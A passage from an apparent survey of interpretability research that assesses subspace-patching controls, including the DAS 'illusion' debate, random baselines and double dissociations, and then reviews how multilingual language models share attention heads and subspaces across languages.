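Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that a direction the model really uses can also have a disconnected part, and showed this with a toy network from the original paper. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$ for an input $x$, and its output, twice the second unit plus the third, equals $x$. The third unit carries the signal. But when they removed the disconnected part of that unit's direction, the patch kept only 20% of its effect, so the test would reject the correct direction.

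The 20% figure holds only if the remaining direction is left shorter than length 1. The patching formula of Makelov and colleagues requires length 1, and the remaining direction keeps its full effect when rescaled to that length. The misleading direction, which combines the first two units, also keeps its full effect when rescaled, and it keeps 40% without rescaling. The test therefore can't identify the right direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden units swaps the roles of the directions.

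We can redescribe the earlier example in the same way. Let $a$ be a vector's value along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) and $b$ its value along (0.71, −0.71). Both change with the subject's number, but the second coordinate, $0.71(a - b)$, is always 0 because they cancel. We can therefore describe the component as having either a dormant direction or two active signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues find cancellation implausible as a general explanation because it would have to occur in so many feed-forward networks. Wu and colleagues regard these directions as facts about the model's representations that a good method should be able to find.

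The two groups also disagreed about the strength of the evidence. The feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already pointed out that several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own. A second experiment, on factual knowledge, is more open to criticism because it trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could insert one fixed answer without representing anything general.

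Nobody disputes the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the residual-stream direction gave the predicted answer in 70% of cases and the feed-forward direction in 4%. A direction in the combined attention output of layer 8 succeeded in about 48%. But no single head's output gave a successful direction, and heads 6 and 10, which earlier research had identified as important, together reached less than 20%. The heads seem to carry the signal jointly, so searching one head at a time would have missed it.

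Geiger also co-authored the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). It keeps the term "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Overfitting can't fully explain the effect, because the direction in the name task also worked on new names and templates. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether to call such a direction a false finding or an unused capacity of the model. Either way, a successful patch along it is poor evidence that the model normally relies on the component.

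### Random subspaces and edits of equal length

A replacement can also change many answers without involving any special subspace. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied how language models keep track of facts that hold in different contexts, such as a cup that is blue in reality but green in a painting. They used DAS to find a subspace in Qwen2.5-3B that controls which colour the model names. On new items, replacing it switched the answer to the painting's colour at these rates:

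| Subspace replaced | Rate of switching |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.583 |
| Difference of means | 0.583 |
| One learned direction | 0.883 |
| Two learned directions | 0.967 |
| Four or more learned directions | 1.000 |

Without the baseline in the first row, the difference of means would look like a partial success. Steele and colleagues attribute the high baseline to leakage, since a replacement along any single direction in this setup lets some of the painting's colour through. Measured from that baseline, two learned directions achieved 92% of the possible improvement. The baseline has to come from the same experiment because it varies between experiments. In a related test, random eight-dimensional subspaces switched only 28% to 38% of answers.

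A random subspace with the same number of dimensions may still be too weak a control. In a residual stream with 768 dimensions, a random 20-dimensional subspace contains on average only 2.6% of a vector's squared length. Replacing the vector's component in that subspace changes the vector much less than replacing its component along 20 directions in which activations vary strongly. A fairer control also changes the vector by the same distance.

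Steele and colleagues did this when they added the difference of means to the activations instead of replacing a component. The answer switched at a rate of 0.48, but 20 random directions of the same length produced rates from 0.16 to 0.58. They chose the best-performing strength for each random direction, as they had for the difference of means. In another check, three random directions tested at the same layer gave rates between 0.02 and 0.57. A study with only one random control could have reached very different conclusions depending on which direction it drew.

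These controls show that the learned subspace is special, but they don't show what it represents. The experiment replaced activations in layer 34 of 36, while the heads that write the colours to the output are mostly in layers 31 to 33. By layer 34, the subspace might contain the selected colour rather than the context that determines it.

### Removing a subspace from the heads that write to it

If the model uses a subspace, removing it should do the most damage in the heads that normally write to it. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, compared each head's output with what its average attention over a large collection of texts would predict. Among the heads that departed most from this average were some that track position. Adler and colleagues identified a 20-dimensional subspace for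 this information and removed it from the output of selected heads:

| Removal | Increase in prediction loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Position subspace, in heads that write to it | 0.0117 |
| Position subspace, in layer-1 heads that don't | 0.0003 |
| Random 20-dimensional subspace | 0.0011 |

The loss was 38 times as large in the heads that write to the subspace as in the others. So the procedure doesn't harm all heads equally, but the ratio overstates the result, because the layer-1 heads had little in that subspace to remove and a very small loss was likely. Removing a random subspace is a harder comparison. The ratio there is about 11, though this may also have removed less of the heads' output.

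The effect is also small in absolute terms. An increase in loss of 0.0117 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.2%. The increase was largest on numbers, so the average over all text probably understates how much some predictions depend on the subspace.

### Double dissociation

A subspace may matter because it carries information for one task, or because every task depends on it. A double dissociation test distinguishes these cases using two subspaces and two tasks. If each subspace carries information for a different task, removing it should harm mainly that task.

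Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found this pattern in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. In one experiment, each sequence consisted of rolls of a loaded die. Three common dice produced 90% of the training sequences, and many rarer ones produced the rest. The model could predict the next roll by recognising a common die or, if the die was unfamiliar, by estimating its odds from the rolls so far. The table shows how much of the benefit of seeing earlier rolls the model lost:

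| Subspace removed | Common dice | Unfamiliar dice |
|---|---|---|
| For recognising common dice | 211% | 12% |
| For estimating unfamiliar dice | 4% | 96% |

Removing the same number of random directions worsened performance by about 3%. The pattern was the same in two other tasks, one using sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous one and the other using linear regression.

A loss of 211% means the model predicted much worse than if it had learned nothing from the earlier rolls, so the edit did more than remove that information. For the second subspace, Yan and colleagues subtracted more than the whole component, which reverses the signal instead of deleting it. The selectivity is convincing, but the percentages don't measure how much each subspace contributes in a normal run.

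The two subspaces were also nearly perpendicular, but this is much weaker evidence that they have different functions. In a model with 128 dimensions, like the one for the dice, two random directions are typically nearly perpendicular too, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. Yan and colleagues found similar geometry in 12 pretrained language models, but they haven't yet tested it by intervening in those models.

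Steele and colleagues did find a double dissociation in a pretrained model. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule for sorting objects, in which blue and green ones go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. They then trained one subspace to change the colour the model named and another to change the recipient:

| Subspace replaced | Colour changed | Recipient changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
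| Trained on the recipient | 0.32 | 1.00 |

The model can therefore name one colour and still sort the object by another. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where the subspace trained on the colour also changed the recipient in 49% of cases.

A search can miss a double dissociation because of the kind of subspace it allows. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examined a network that judges either motion or colour, depending on the context. When the two subspaces had to be perpendicular, there was almost no double dissociation at any size from 2 to 50 dimensions. It appeared only when they did not have to be perpendicular.

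Suppose motion lies along (1, 0) and colour along (0.8, 0.6). Projecting out the motion direction shortens the colour vector from length 1 to 0.6, so removing motion harms colour judgements even if the network processes the two separately. DAS uses only perpendicular directions, so it could miss this kind of separation.

### A subspace that carries image content

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) combined several of these controls in *Believing Is Seeing*, a study of models that answer questions about images. They used pictures that contradict a model's learned associations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. The model's answer sometimes matched the image and sometimes matched the learned association. In three LLaVA models, they removed the 256 directions along which activations at the image positions varied most.

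Removing the subspace reversed 34% to 42% of the answers that had followed the image, but only 3% to 5% of those that had followed the expectation. Removing random or low-variance subspaces of the same size reversed almost no answers of either kind. When Vankadaru and DuTell removed the subspace at the answer position instead, expectation-based answers changed at least as often as image-based ones.

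Turning a picture grey weakened the model's preference for the answer the picture showed. They also copied activations from the grey version into a run on the original picture, but only along the 256 directions in layers 16 to 24. This reproduced about two thirds of the weakening, or nine tenths as much as replacing the whole vectors did. That close match with whole-vector replacement distinguishes this subspace from the feed-forward direction in GPT-2.

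There is good evidence that these models rely on the subspace for information about the image, but weaker evidence that it has a special role in resolving conflicts. Some asymmetry was likely because answers that did not depend on the picture had little image information to lose. The effect of replacing the subspace was also no larger than the subspace's share of the variance, and Vankadaru and DuTell found no smaller subspace specific to the decision.

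They set three criteria in advance for testing other architectures. Removing the subspace had to reverse more image-based answers than removing either of two control subspaces, and more image-based than expectation-based answers. Setting the subspace to its mean had to produce at least half the effect of setting the whole vector to its mean, while doing this to the controls had to produce less than a fifth of that effect. Four of six models passed. In Gemma-3, removing a random subspace reversed more image-based answers than removing the chosen one, and Idefics2 narrowly missed the third criterion. With other sizes and versions included, only five of eleven models passed, so the result doesn't hold for image models in general.

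### Before claiming that a model relies on a subspace

The claim needs several kinds of evidence, whether the subspace represents a colour, a position or the language of a text:

1. **Replacement works on new prompts.** It should produce the predicted answer more often than random subspaces with the same number of dimensions and edits of the same length. The comparison should include many random draws from the same experiment.
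2. **Removal harms the task selectively.** It should do much more damage to this task than to comparable ones. A small effect doesn't rule out reliance, because other components may compensate.
3. **Replacing the whole vector agrees.** It should move the answer in the same direction, and the subspace should keep most of its effect without any disconnected part. The diagonal in the two-coordinate example could pass the first two tests, but it fails this one.
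4. **Some component normally writes to the subspace.** Removing the subspace from that component's output should affect the answer. This matters most when the third test is inconclusive, as in the toy network.

A subspace that passes only the first test may still be useful for controlling a model. Passing all four tests is evidence that the model relies on the subspace, but only for the outputs tested. For example, in Qwen2.5-3B, the subspace that fully controlled which colour the model named had no effect on its answer about who received the object.

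## Which attention heads different languages rely on

To make verbs agree with their subjects, a multilingual model must write "are" after "the keys" in English and "sont" after "les clés" in French. It could use the same attention heads in both languages, different heads in each, or shared heads that carry a different signal in each. The answer affects whether results from tests done only in English apply to other languages.

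### Similar attention in Chinese and English

In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared attention in English and Chinese on 400 short chains of cause and effect. One reads "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", and the model must state the final result of the toaster heating. The Chinese versions have the same parts in the same order. Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model from Alibaba, answered about 91% correctly in both languages. For each of 13 sentence parts, such as the first subject or the word "then", the researchers measured the share of attention it received from later positions. They added up these shares over the 16 heads of each layer.

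Attention to each part rose and fell at similar layers in English and Chinese. Attention to the subject of the final effect, for example, peaked at layers 17 and 18 in both. But subjects and the words for "once" and "if" received more attention in Chinese, while verbs, "then" and "therefore" received more in English. Wang and colleagues connect this with grammar, since Chinese speakers often omit the subject, so a subject that does appear may carry more information.

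The two languages could have similar curves while using different heads, because each curve sums attention over all the heads in a layer. Suppose one head gives the subject 0.30 of its attention in English and 0.10 in Chinese, while another gives it 0.10 in English and 0.30 in Chinese. The total is 0.40 in both languages. Even if every head had the same attention weights in both languages, a head's output might affect the model's prediction in one language but not the other. Some of the similarity may also come from the matched prompts. "Once" opens the chain in both versions, so part of the attention it receives could be due to an attention sink.

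### Patching heads in 29 languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) measured which attention heads affect subject-verb agreement in 29 languages. In the tested cases, the verb changes with the subject in 24 of these languages, only in the third person singular in English ("speak", "speaks"), and not at all in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. The study used six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

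Every prompt had the form "Conjugation of the verb … in present tense:", translated into each language tested, followed by a pronoun and the start of the verb. In Spanish, "Yo met" should continue with "o" (I put) and "Tú met" with "es" (you put). Gidi and colleagues patched one head at a time between prompts that differed only in the pronoun and averaged the effect over 50 pairs, which gave one number per head for each language. Within each model, they then correlated the absolute values of these numbers between languages.

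They measured the effect of a patch in two ways. Target-logit recovery is the rise in the logit of the right ending, which can be computed even in Swedish, where "talar" (speak) is right for every subject. Minimal-pair recovery, used in earlier patching experiments, is the share of the gap in logit difference that the patch closes, so it requires two different endings.

Among the languages that inflect the verb, the maps for minimal-pair recovery had an average correlation of 0.59. The average was positive for every change of subject. It was lowest (0.50) for switching from "they" to "we" as the source of the patch, and highest (0.69) for switching between "I" and "you" in one direction. Correlations varied widely across pairs of languages, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The maps were less similar under target-logit recovery, which also picks up heads that make an ending more likely without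 helping to choose between the two endings.

In every model family, two inflecting languages had much more similar maps under target-logit recovery than an inflecting and a non-inflecting language did. In all six models, the English map was more like those of the inflecting languages when the change of subject required a different English verb form (as between "I" and "he") than when it did not (as between "I" and "you"). Gidi and colleagues conclude that languages share heads when they require the same grammatical operation.

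The low similarity for non-inflecting languages is weaker evidence than the high similarity for inflecting ones. If "talar" is right for both subjects, a patch has little to restore, and the map may consist mostly of small, unsystematic effects. Such maps would correlate poorly even if the languages used the same heads. The maps for non-inflecting languages were in fact fairly dissimilar from one another, even though Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are closely related. This may also explain part of the shift in English, where the verb ending changes only with some changes of subject.

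The study also measured where the 20 most influential heads attended when the model chose the ending. In inflecting languages, they gave 0.29 of their attention to the pronoun, 0.02 to the infinitive and 0.69 to everything else. In non-inflecting languages, the shares were 0.18, 0.06 and 0.76. When the same head was influential in two inflecting languages, its attention profiles had an average similarity of 0.93. High similarity is easy to get with these profiles, because they have only three categories and one of them dominates. The two average profiles above have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although Gidi and colleagues treat them as clearly different.

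Agreement in ordinary sentences may involve other heads. The prompt is framed as a conjugation exercise and puts the pronoun directly before the verb, whereas in "The keys to the cabinet" the model has to pick the subject from two nouns. Spanish and Italian speakers also usually omit the pronoun. The study included only verbs whose two forms differ only in the last token. Spanish "meto" and "metes" qualify because both start with the token "met", but "conozco" and "conoces" (I know, you know) do not, because the model splits them differently. The study also included only prompts that the model completed correctly, so the maps describe successful agreement and can't explain errors.

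Because the patches always stayed within one language, a high correlation shows that the same heads matter in two languages, but not that they pass on the same signal. Ignoring the signs also means that a head counts as shared even if it promotes the right ending in one language and opposes it in another.

### Retrieval heads and the random-head control

Some heads, called retrieval heads, help a model copy information from a long text. To find them, researchers hide a sentence in the text and ask a question that only this sentence answers. When the model writes a token from the hidden sentence, a retrieval head attends most strongly to that token in the text. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, looked for retrieval heads for English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. They counted a head as a retrieval head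 if it did this for at least 1% of the hidden sentence's tokens on average.

| Model | Retrieval heads found in all five languages | Found in only one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 41.5% | 25.9% |

The score uses only attention weights, so these percentages describe the heads' activity. They also depend on which languages are tested. When Patel and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on seven languages, the shared portion shrank, as expected, since a head must pass in every language to count as shared.

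They then put the hidden sentence in English and asked for the answer in another language. For answers in English, the hidden sentence was in Chinese. A retrieval-transition head attends most strongly to the source word that corresponds to the word the model is writing. Another language model matched the words, and a human annotator found that about a third of its English–Chinese matches were wrong. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 15 strongest retrieval heads and the 15 strongest retrieval-transition heads had only two in common for English, German and Swahili, six for Chinese and none for Afrikaans. The strongest transition heads were mostly in the middle layers, while many of the strongest retrieval heads were in the last few.

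To measure reliance, Patel and colleagues disabled the strongest heads of each kind and gave the models tasks entirely in one language. They also disabled equally many random heads. On a test of mathematical word problems, Llama 3.1 8B normally solved 73.2% in English and 48.0% in Swahili. The table gives the loss in percentage points:

| Heads disabled | Language | Random heads | Retrieval heads | Transition heads |
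|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | English | 0.8 | 1.2 | 52.0 |
| 15 | Swahili | 19.6 | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| 25 | English | 4.0 | 17.2 | 69.6 |
| 25 | Swahili | 20.8 | 29.2 | 45.6 |
| 50 | English | 6.0 | 52.4 | 70.4 |
| 50 | Swahili | 34.0 | 44.0 | 44.8 |

Disabling 25 retrieval heads lowers the score by 29.2 points in Swahili and 17.2 in English, while disabling random heads instead lowers it by 20.8 and 4.0. The additional loss from choosing retrieval heads is therefore 8.4 points in Swahili and 13.2 in English, so the larger total loss in Swahili doesn't show that Swahili relies on these heads more than English does. The model's ability to solve these problems in Swahili seems fragile, so that almost any damage lowers the score.

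Even this correction is uncertain. Disabling 15 random heads lowered Swahili accuracy by 19.6 points, while disabling 15 retrieval heads did not lower it at all, perhaps because the random set happened to include a head that the model needs for Swahili. With 50 heads disabled, Swahili accuracy is so low that the test can hardly distinguish the two kinds of head.

Disabling the transition heads did more damage than disabling random ones in every row. The models evidently rely on them, but perhaps not for moving between languages, since these tasks involved no translation and performance in English fell too. Without them, the models often stopped writing coherent text. For Qwen2.5-7B on German exam questions, another language model classed 64% of the errors as incoherent after the transition heads were disabled, compared with 13% after the retrieval heads were disabled. But on the Chinese version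 of the exam, Llama 3.1 8B lost more without its retrieval heads (10.7 points) than without its transition heads (6.7 points).

The method of disabling heads also complicates the comparison. Patel and colleagues describe replacing all of a head's attention scores with the same large negative number, which they expect to bring its weights close to zero. But a softmax turns equal scores into equal weights that sum to 1, so the intervention as described makes the head average over all positions instead of switching it off.

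### Recalling facts through English heads

A model may answer a question in another language by using the heads it uses in English. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama-3.2-3B with prompts such as "The main religion in Thailand is" in English and five other languages. The model completed only 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly. The study converted the vector at the last position into token scores at every layer, as Geva and colleagues had done for "Iron Man". On Japanese prompts that the model answered correctly, the English answer ranked first on average at layer 21, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers.

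For each type of fact, Lu and colleagues used activation patching on English prompts to find the five most important heads, then ablated these heads on non-English prompts. Accuracy fell significantly on prompts the model had answered correctly. On prompts it had answered wrongly, the ablation had little or no effect on the scores of the correct answer or the model's own answer. They conclude that the model relies on the English heads when it succeeds in other languages and fails to engage them when it doesn't.

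The difference could also arise because a run that produces a wrong answer contains little correct information to lose, but a further experiment makes that explanation less likely. Lu and colleagues averaged the model's activations on prompts that included five example facts, then added this average to an early layer on prompts without examples. Ablating the English heads then hurt performance in the cases where it had previously made no difference. So the heads could contribute to those answers, but the original prompts had not caused them to.

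Attention heads can't account for all the errors. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21, but the model failed to convert it into the language of the prompt. In the late layers that perform this conversion, restoring a feed-forward network repaired an average of 9.8% of the damage from a corrupted prompt, compared with 2.7% for attention heads.

*Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes a different explanation for questions that require two facts. When asked in English for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "Washington", but when asked in Italian it answered "Toronto". The study used a fast approximation to patching to rank the heads in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic, and seven of the ten most important heads were the same in all four. Ablating the top 40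 reduced accuracy from 87% to almost zero, while ablating random heads had little effect.

According to Sun and colleagues, the Italian question engages the right heads, but they retrieve the wrong information. They report that one head attended to neurons associated with America in English and with Canada in Italian. (Heads attend to positions, so presumably it read what those neurons had written there.) When they amplified the America neurons and suppressed the Canada ones, the model answered "Washington" in Italian too. This shows that the model can use the right country once it has it, but not that the head caused the error, because strengthening "America" should favour "Washington" wherever the mistake arose. Giving the head its English attention weights during the Italian run would be a more direct test.

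They also retrained the top 40 heads on 2,000 Japanese questions. Average accuracy on new questions in eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%, with gains in all eight, as one might expect if retraining repaired a shared mechanism. But a control labelled "Bottom-100", which presumably retrained the 100 lowest-ranked heads, reached 17.6%, so about two thirds of the improvement didn't depend on choosing the important heads. Before retraining, the model also answered only 23.0% of questions correctly in English, where the routing supposedly works.

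In both accounts, the model processes other languages with heads it also uses for English, but less successfully. Lu and colleagues have better evidence for their explanation of the errors, because they ablated the heads separately on right and wrong answers. Sun and colleagues also ablated random heads, which makes theirs the better-controlled test of whether the heads matter. Both explanations could be correct, since one study concerns single facts and the other requires the model to pass an intermediate answer to a second step.

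### Separate heads for language and meaning

Translation makes it possible to separate what depends on the language from what doesn't. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) gave models five example translations and a new sentence, then corrupted the examples in one of two ways. Some prompts had correct translations in a mixture of other languages, so the examples no longer indicated the target language. Patching heads from normal prompts into these identifies heads that convey the target language. Other prompts had examples in the target language that were unrelated to the source sentences. Patching heads from normal prompts into those identifies heads that convey the instruction to preserve the meaning.

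The study covered translation between English and ten other languages, in both directions. In Gemma-3-12B, fewer than 1% of the heads had a markedly larger effect than the rest, and these were largely the same for all 20 directions. The language heads and meaning heads were mostly different. About 23% of the top 5% of language heads were also among the top 5% of meaning heads (a Jaccard index of 0.13), compared with the 5% expected by chance.

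Ablating as few as 1% of the heads damaged translation in ways that matched these roles:

| Heads ablated | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Sharp collapse, with several languages mixed in one sentence | Gradual decline, still in English |
| Meaning heads | Gradual decline, with much of the source repeated | Sharp decline, still in English |

Ablating random heads did much less harm. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that English is the model's default, so it needs the language heads mainly to write in other languages. This might also help explain why Sia and colleagues found that models could stop attending to the example translations at an earlier layer when translating into English.

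Adding these heads' outputs can also make the model translate without an instruction. Lasnier and colleagues recorded the average outputs of the top 1% of language heads and the top 1% of meaning heads on normal prompts, then added them while the model processed a sentence with no instruction. The translations were about as good as with an explicit instruction, but adding only one kind of output worked poorly. Meaning-head outputs recorded for one pair of languages also worked for others, except in some cases involving Wolof, which the model writes badly. The language heads' outputs depended on the target language. The top language head's output favoured tokens such as "French" and "Quebec" for French, and "Tanzania" and "Kenya" for Swahili. The same small group of heads can therefore matter in every translation direction while carrying different information in each. Every direction tested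 had English on one side, so it is unknown from this experiment whether this also holds between, say, Hindi and Japanese.

### Heads that matter mainly to one language

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, argue that models also contain language-specific heads. They used gradients to estimate how much worse a model would predict Wikipedia text in each language without each head. Some heads ranked highly in every language, and removing these language-general heads from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, lowered its average score for summaries from 78.5 to 66.2. Removing random heads lowered it only to 77.7. They then excluded the general heads and classified the remaining heads in each language's top 2% as specific to that language.

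Removing a language's specific heads increased its perplexity much more than removing random heads. A selection of the results:

| Model and language | Intact model | Random heads removed | Specific heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Aya-23-8B, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Mistral-7B, Greek | 2.73 | 2.76 | 3.41 |

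Liu and colleagues also removed each language's heads and tested the model on all the other languages. Performance in almost every language fell most when its own heads were removed. The general fragility of a language such as Swahili can't explain this pattern, because the comparison is between different sets of heads within the same language. Patel and colleagues disabled each language's own heads but didn't report the effect on other languages, so their results can't show that a head matters for one language in particular.

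The heads most important to a particular language also influence which language a model writes in. Mistral-7B often summarised non-English articles in English, and only 35% of its summaries of Vietnamese articles were in Vietnamese. After Liu and colleagues disabled the 5% of its heads most important to English, all of these summaries were in Vietnamese.

These results are compatible with substantial sharing, since the study set aside the heads that all languages need before looking for specific ones. An invented example with ten heads shows how the same measurements can support both claims:

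| Head | Importance in language 1 | Importance in language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 |
| Seven others | 0 | 0 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.90, so a study that compares whole maps would report strong sharing. Without head A, each language has its own most important head and the correlation over the remaining nine heads is −0.13, so a study that reports only one of these results would be correct but incomplete.

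The tasks also differ. The evidence for shared heads comes mostly from narrower operations that many languages have in common, such as verb agreement, fact recall and translation. The evidence for language-specific heads comes mostly from perplexity on ordinary text such as Wikipedia, which depends on everything needed to write a language, including its spelling and common phrases, so some heads could plausibly serve only one language.

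Studies still disagree about which heads control the output language. Lasnier and colleagues found largely the same heads for every target language, whereas Liu and colleagues could change the output language by disabling heads associated with English. Both findings could hold if the shared heads are among the general heads that Liu and colleagues excluded, and other heads favour one language by default. Nobody seems to have checked this by running both methods on the same model.

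## Whether languages share the same task-relevant subspaces

A model may use the same attention head for agreement in two languages but different directions in that head's output. The head might encode "plural" along one direction for "the keys" and another for "les clés", so researchers also compare the subspaces.

### Language subspace and task subspace

When a multilingual model reads "les clés", its activations have to encode at least that the text is French and that the subject is plural. A language subspace contains the directions that distinguish French from other languages. A task subspace contains the directions the task depends on, which in this case encode the subject's number. If languages share the task subspace, replacing the activation inside it should change "is" to "are" in English and "est" to "sont" in French without changing the language.

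Researchers separate the effects of language from those of task-relevant features, such as grammatical number, by varying one at a time. Activations for the same sentence in several languages differ mainly because of the language, while activations for singular and plural sentences in one language differ mainly because of number. The separation is imperfect because translating a sentence also changes its tokens and wording, and because the output language is part of the task when the model is translating.

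Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, trained a classifier to recognise the language of each token from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The classifier's weights defined the language subspace, and everything perpendicular to it was the "semantic" subspace. They split the activations at layer 15 into these two parts and carried each part separately through the remaining layers, with the attention weights and neuron activations fixed at their normal values. For a question about the native language of the Dutch mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes, the parts favoured different tokens:

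| Prompt language | From the language subspace | From the rest |
|---|---|---|
| English | a, the, an | Dutch, dut, reported |
| French | né, consid, de | Dutch, holland, Holland |
| German | nicht, keine, eine | Dutch, Holl, Hol |

The answer appears in English even for the French and German prompts. This resembles the finding that Llama-3.2-3B often ranks the English answer highest before converting it. But the experiment only divides up a normal run, so it doesn't show what the model would do if either part were removed. The "semantic" part may also still contain information about the language, because a classifier needs only enough directions to tell the languages apart.

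### Learning a direction in one language and testing it in another

The most direct test of sharing is to find a direction in one language and use it in another. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, did this with DAS, the method that learns directions from their effect on the answer. They covered 15 languages and three grammatical constructions, though not every language has every construction:

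| Construction | Languages | English example | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb number | 12 | The man / The men near the cabinet | is / are |
| Pronoun gender | 13 | James / Mary lied because | he / she |
| Missing object | 7 | I know that / what she saw | the / full stop |

In the last construction, "what" already stands for the thing she saw, so the sentence can end after the verb. After "that", the verb still needs an object.

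Boguraev and colleagues used mGPT and Tiny Aya, each trained on more than 60 languages, and two small Llama 3.2 models. For each language, layer and position in the sentence, they trained a single direction in the residual stream, then tested it on 100 new sentence pairs in every language.

To test the English direction on French, for example, researchers can run the model on "L'homme près de la table" and "Les hommes près de la table". They then replace only the component of the singular run's activation along the English direction with the plural run's, and check whether "sont" gains probability over "est". The test succeeds only if French activations differ along that direction and the later layers respond to the difference in French text.

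Directions transferred between languages in all four models and all three constructions. The effect was significantly stronger than in two controls. One replaced the verb forms with unrelated words such as "dog" and "give", and the other applied a direction trained on one construction to a different one. Early layers carried the information at the subject, and later layers carried it closer to the verb.

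A direction might still encode only the particular words in the templates, such as "is" and its translations, so Boguraev and colleagues tested the directions on other verb forms, such as "has" and "have". For number agreement, transfer to these forms was still significantly stronger than in the controls. For missing objects, the difference from the unrelated-word control was mostly not significant, and pronouns have no suitable alternatives to test. The evidence for an abstract shared direction is therefore strongest for number agreement.

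Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Boguraev and colleagues measured grammatical distance by comparing lists of syntactic features, then used it in a regression to predict how strongly each direction affected each language. Greater distance predicted weaker transfer at all nine positions they analysed. The regression gave each training language and each test language its own average, so the result can't simply reflect a few languages in which every direction works badly. Language family predicted transfer less consistently, since transfer within a family was significantly stronger than transfer overall only at some positions in some models.

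Grammar may not be the cause, however. Languages with similar grammar also tend to share more tokens and more related words, and the study had too little data to separate these influences. Shared tokens can't fully explain the transfer, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

In mGPT, when a language's directions worked well in other languages, directions from other languages also tended to work well in it. Most of these hub languages were grammatically close to many others. Boguraev and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data matters little. Its correlation with being a hub was low for number agreement (0.23) and missing objects (0.20), which fits that conclusion, but it was 0.72 for pronoun gender. With only 7 to 13 languages per construction, none of these correlations is precise.

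Successful transfer makes it less likely that DAS has overfitted one language. It doesn't rule out a pathway that is inactive in normal runs, since languages could share such a pathway too. The experiment shows that one direction can control agreement in several languages, which the shared agreement heads could not establish.

### Redirecting output between French and Spanish

Tang and colleagues studied a task in which the language itself is what the model must infer. Each prompt gave Llama-3-8B examples such as "water → eau" without naming the target language, followed by a new English word. The covariance method they had used for factual relations selected 92 of the 4,096 directions at layer 30. They then took activations from a run with examples in one language and inserted them into a run with examples in the other:

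| Part replaced | French to Spanish | Spanish to French |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 92-dimensional subspace | 66.7% | 65.3% |
| Everything else | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures are the share of cases in which the model switched to the inserted language. The subspace did worse on a related measurement. When Tang and colleagues patched a run that had Spanish examples and scored accuracy on the French word, patching the subspace gave 29.6% accuracy, compared with 52.6% for the whole vector and 73.0% for a normal French prompt. Both measurements seem to insert French activations into Spanish runs, so it is unclear why the subspace results differ so much.

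The subspace may contain the answer itself ("eau") rather than the rule, as with the capitals. A better test would use different words in the two runs.

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) does this with whole activations. In one example, the original prompt asks for a French translation of "I saw the green car", and the inserted activations come from a prompt asking for a Dutch translation of "I saw the red chair". French puts the noun first here and Dutch puts the adjective first, so the next word reveals whether the word order, the language and the content each came from the inserted run. In Llama 3 8B, the outcome depended on the layer:

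| Layer replaced | Next word | What came from the Dutch run |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | voiture (French, "car") | Nothing |
| From 14 | verte (French, "green") | Word order |
| From 17 | groene (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| From 19 | rode (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and content |

The output language can therefore change without the content changing, but in this example only when the replacement happens between layers 17 and 19. By layer 30, the replacement also changes the content, which adds to the doubt about the French–Spanish subspace. The same sequence appeared in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type. The stage that changed only word order had a weak effect, raising the probability of the corresponding word by at most 0.10 on average.

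### Removing the language subspace

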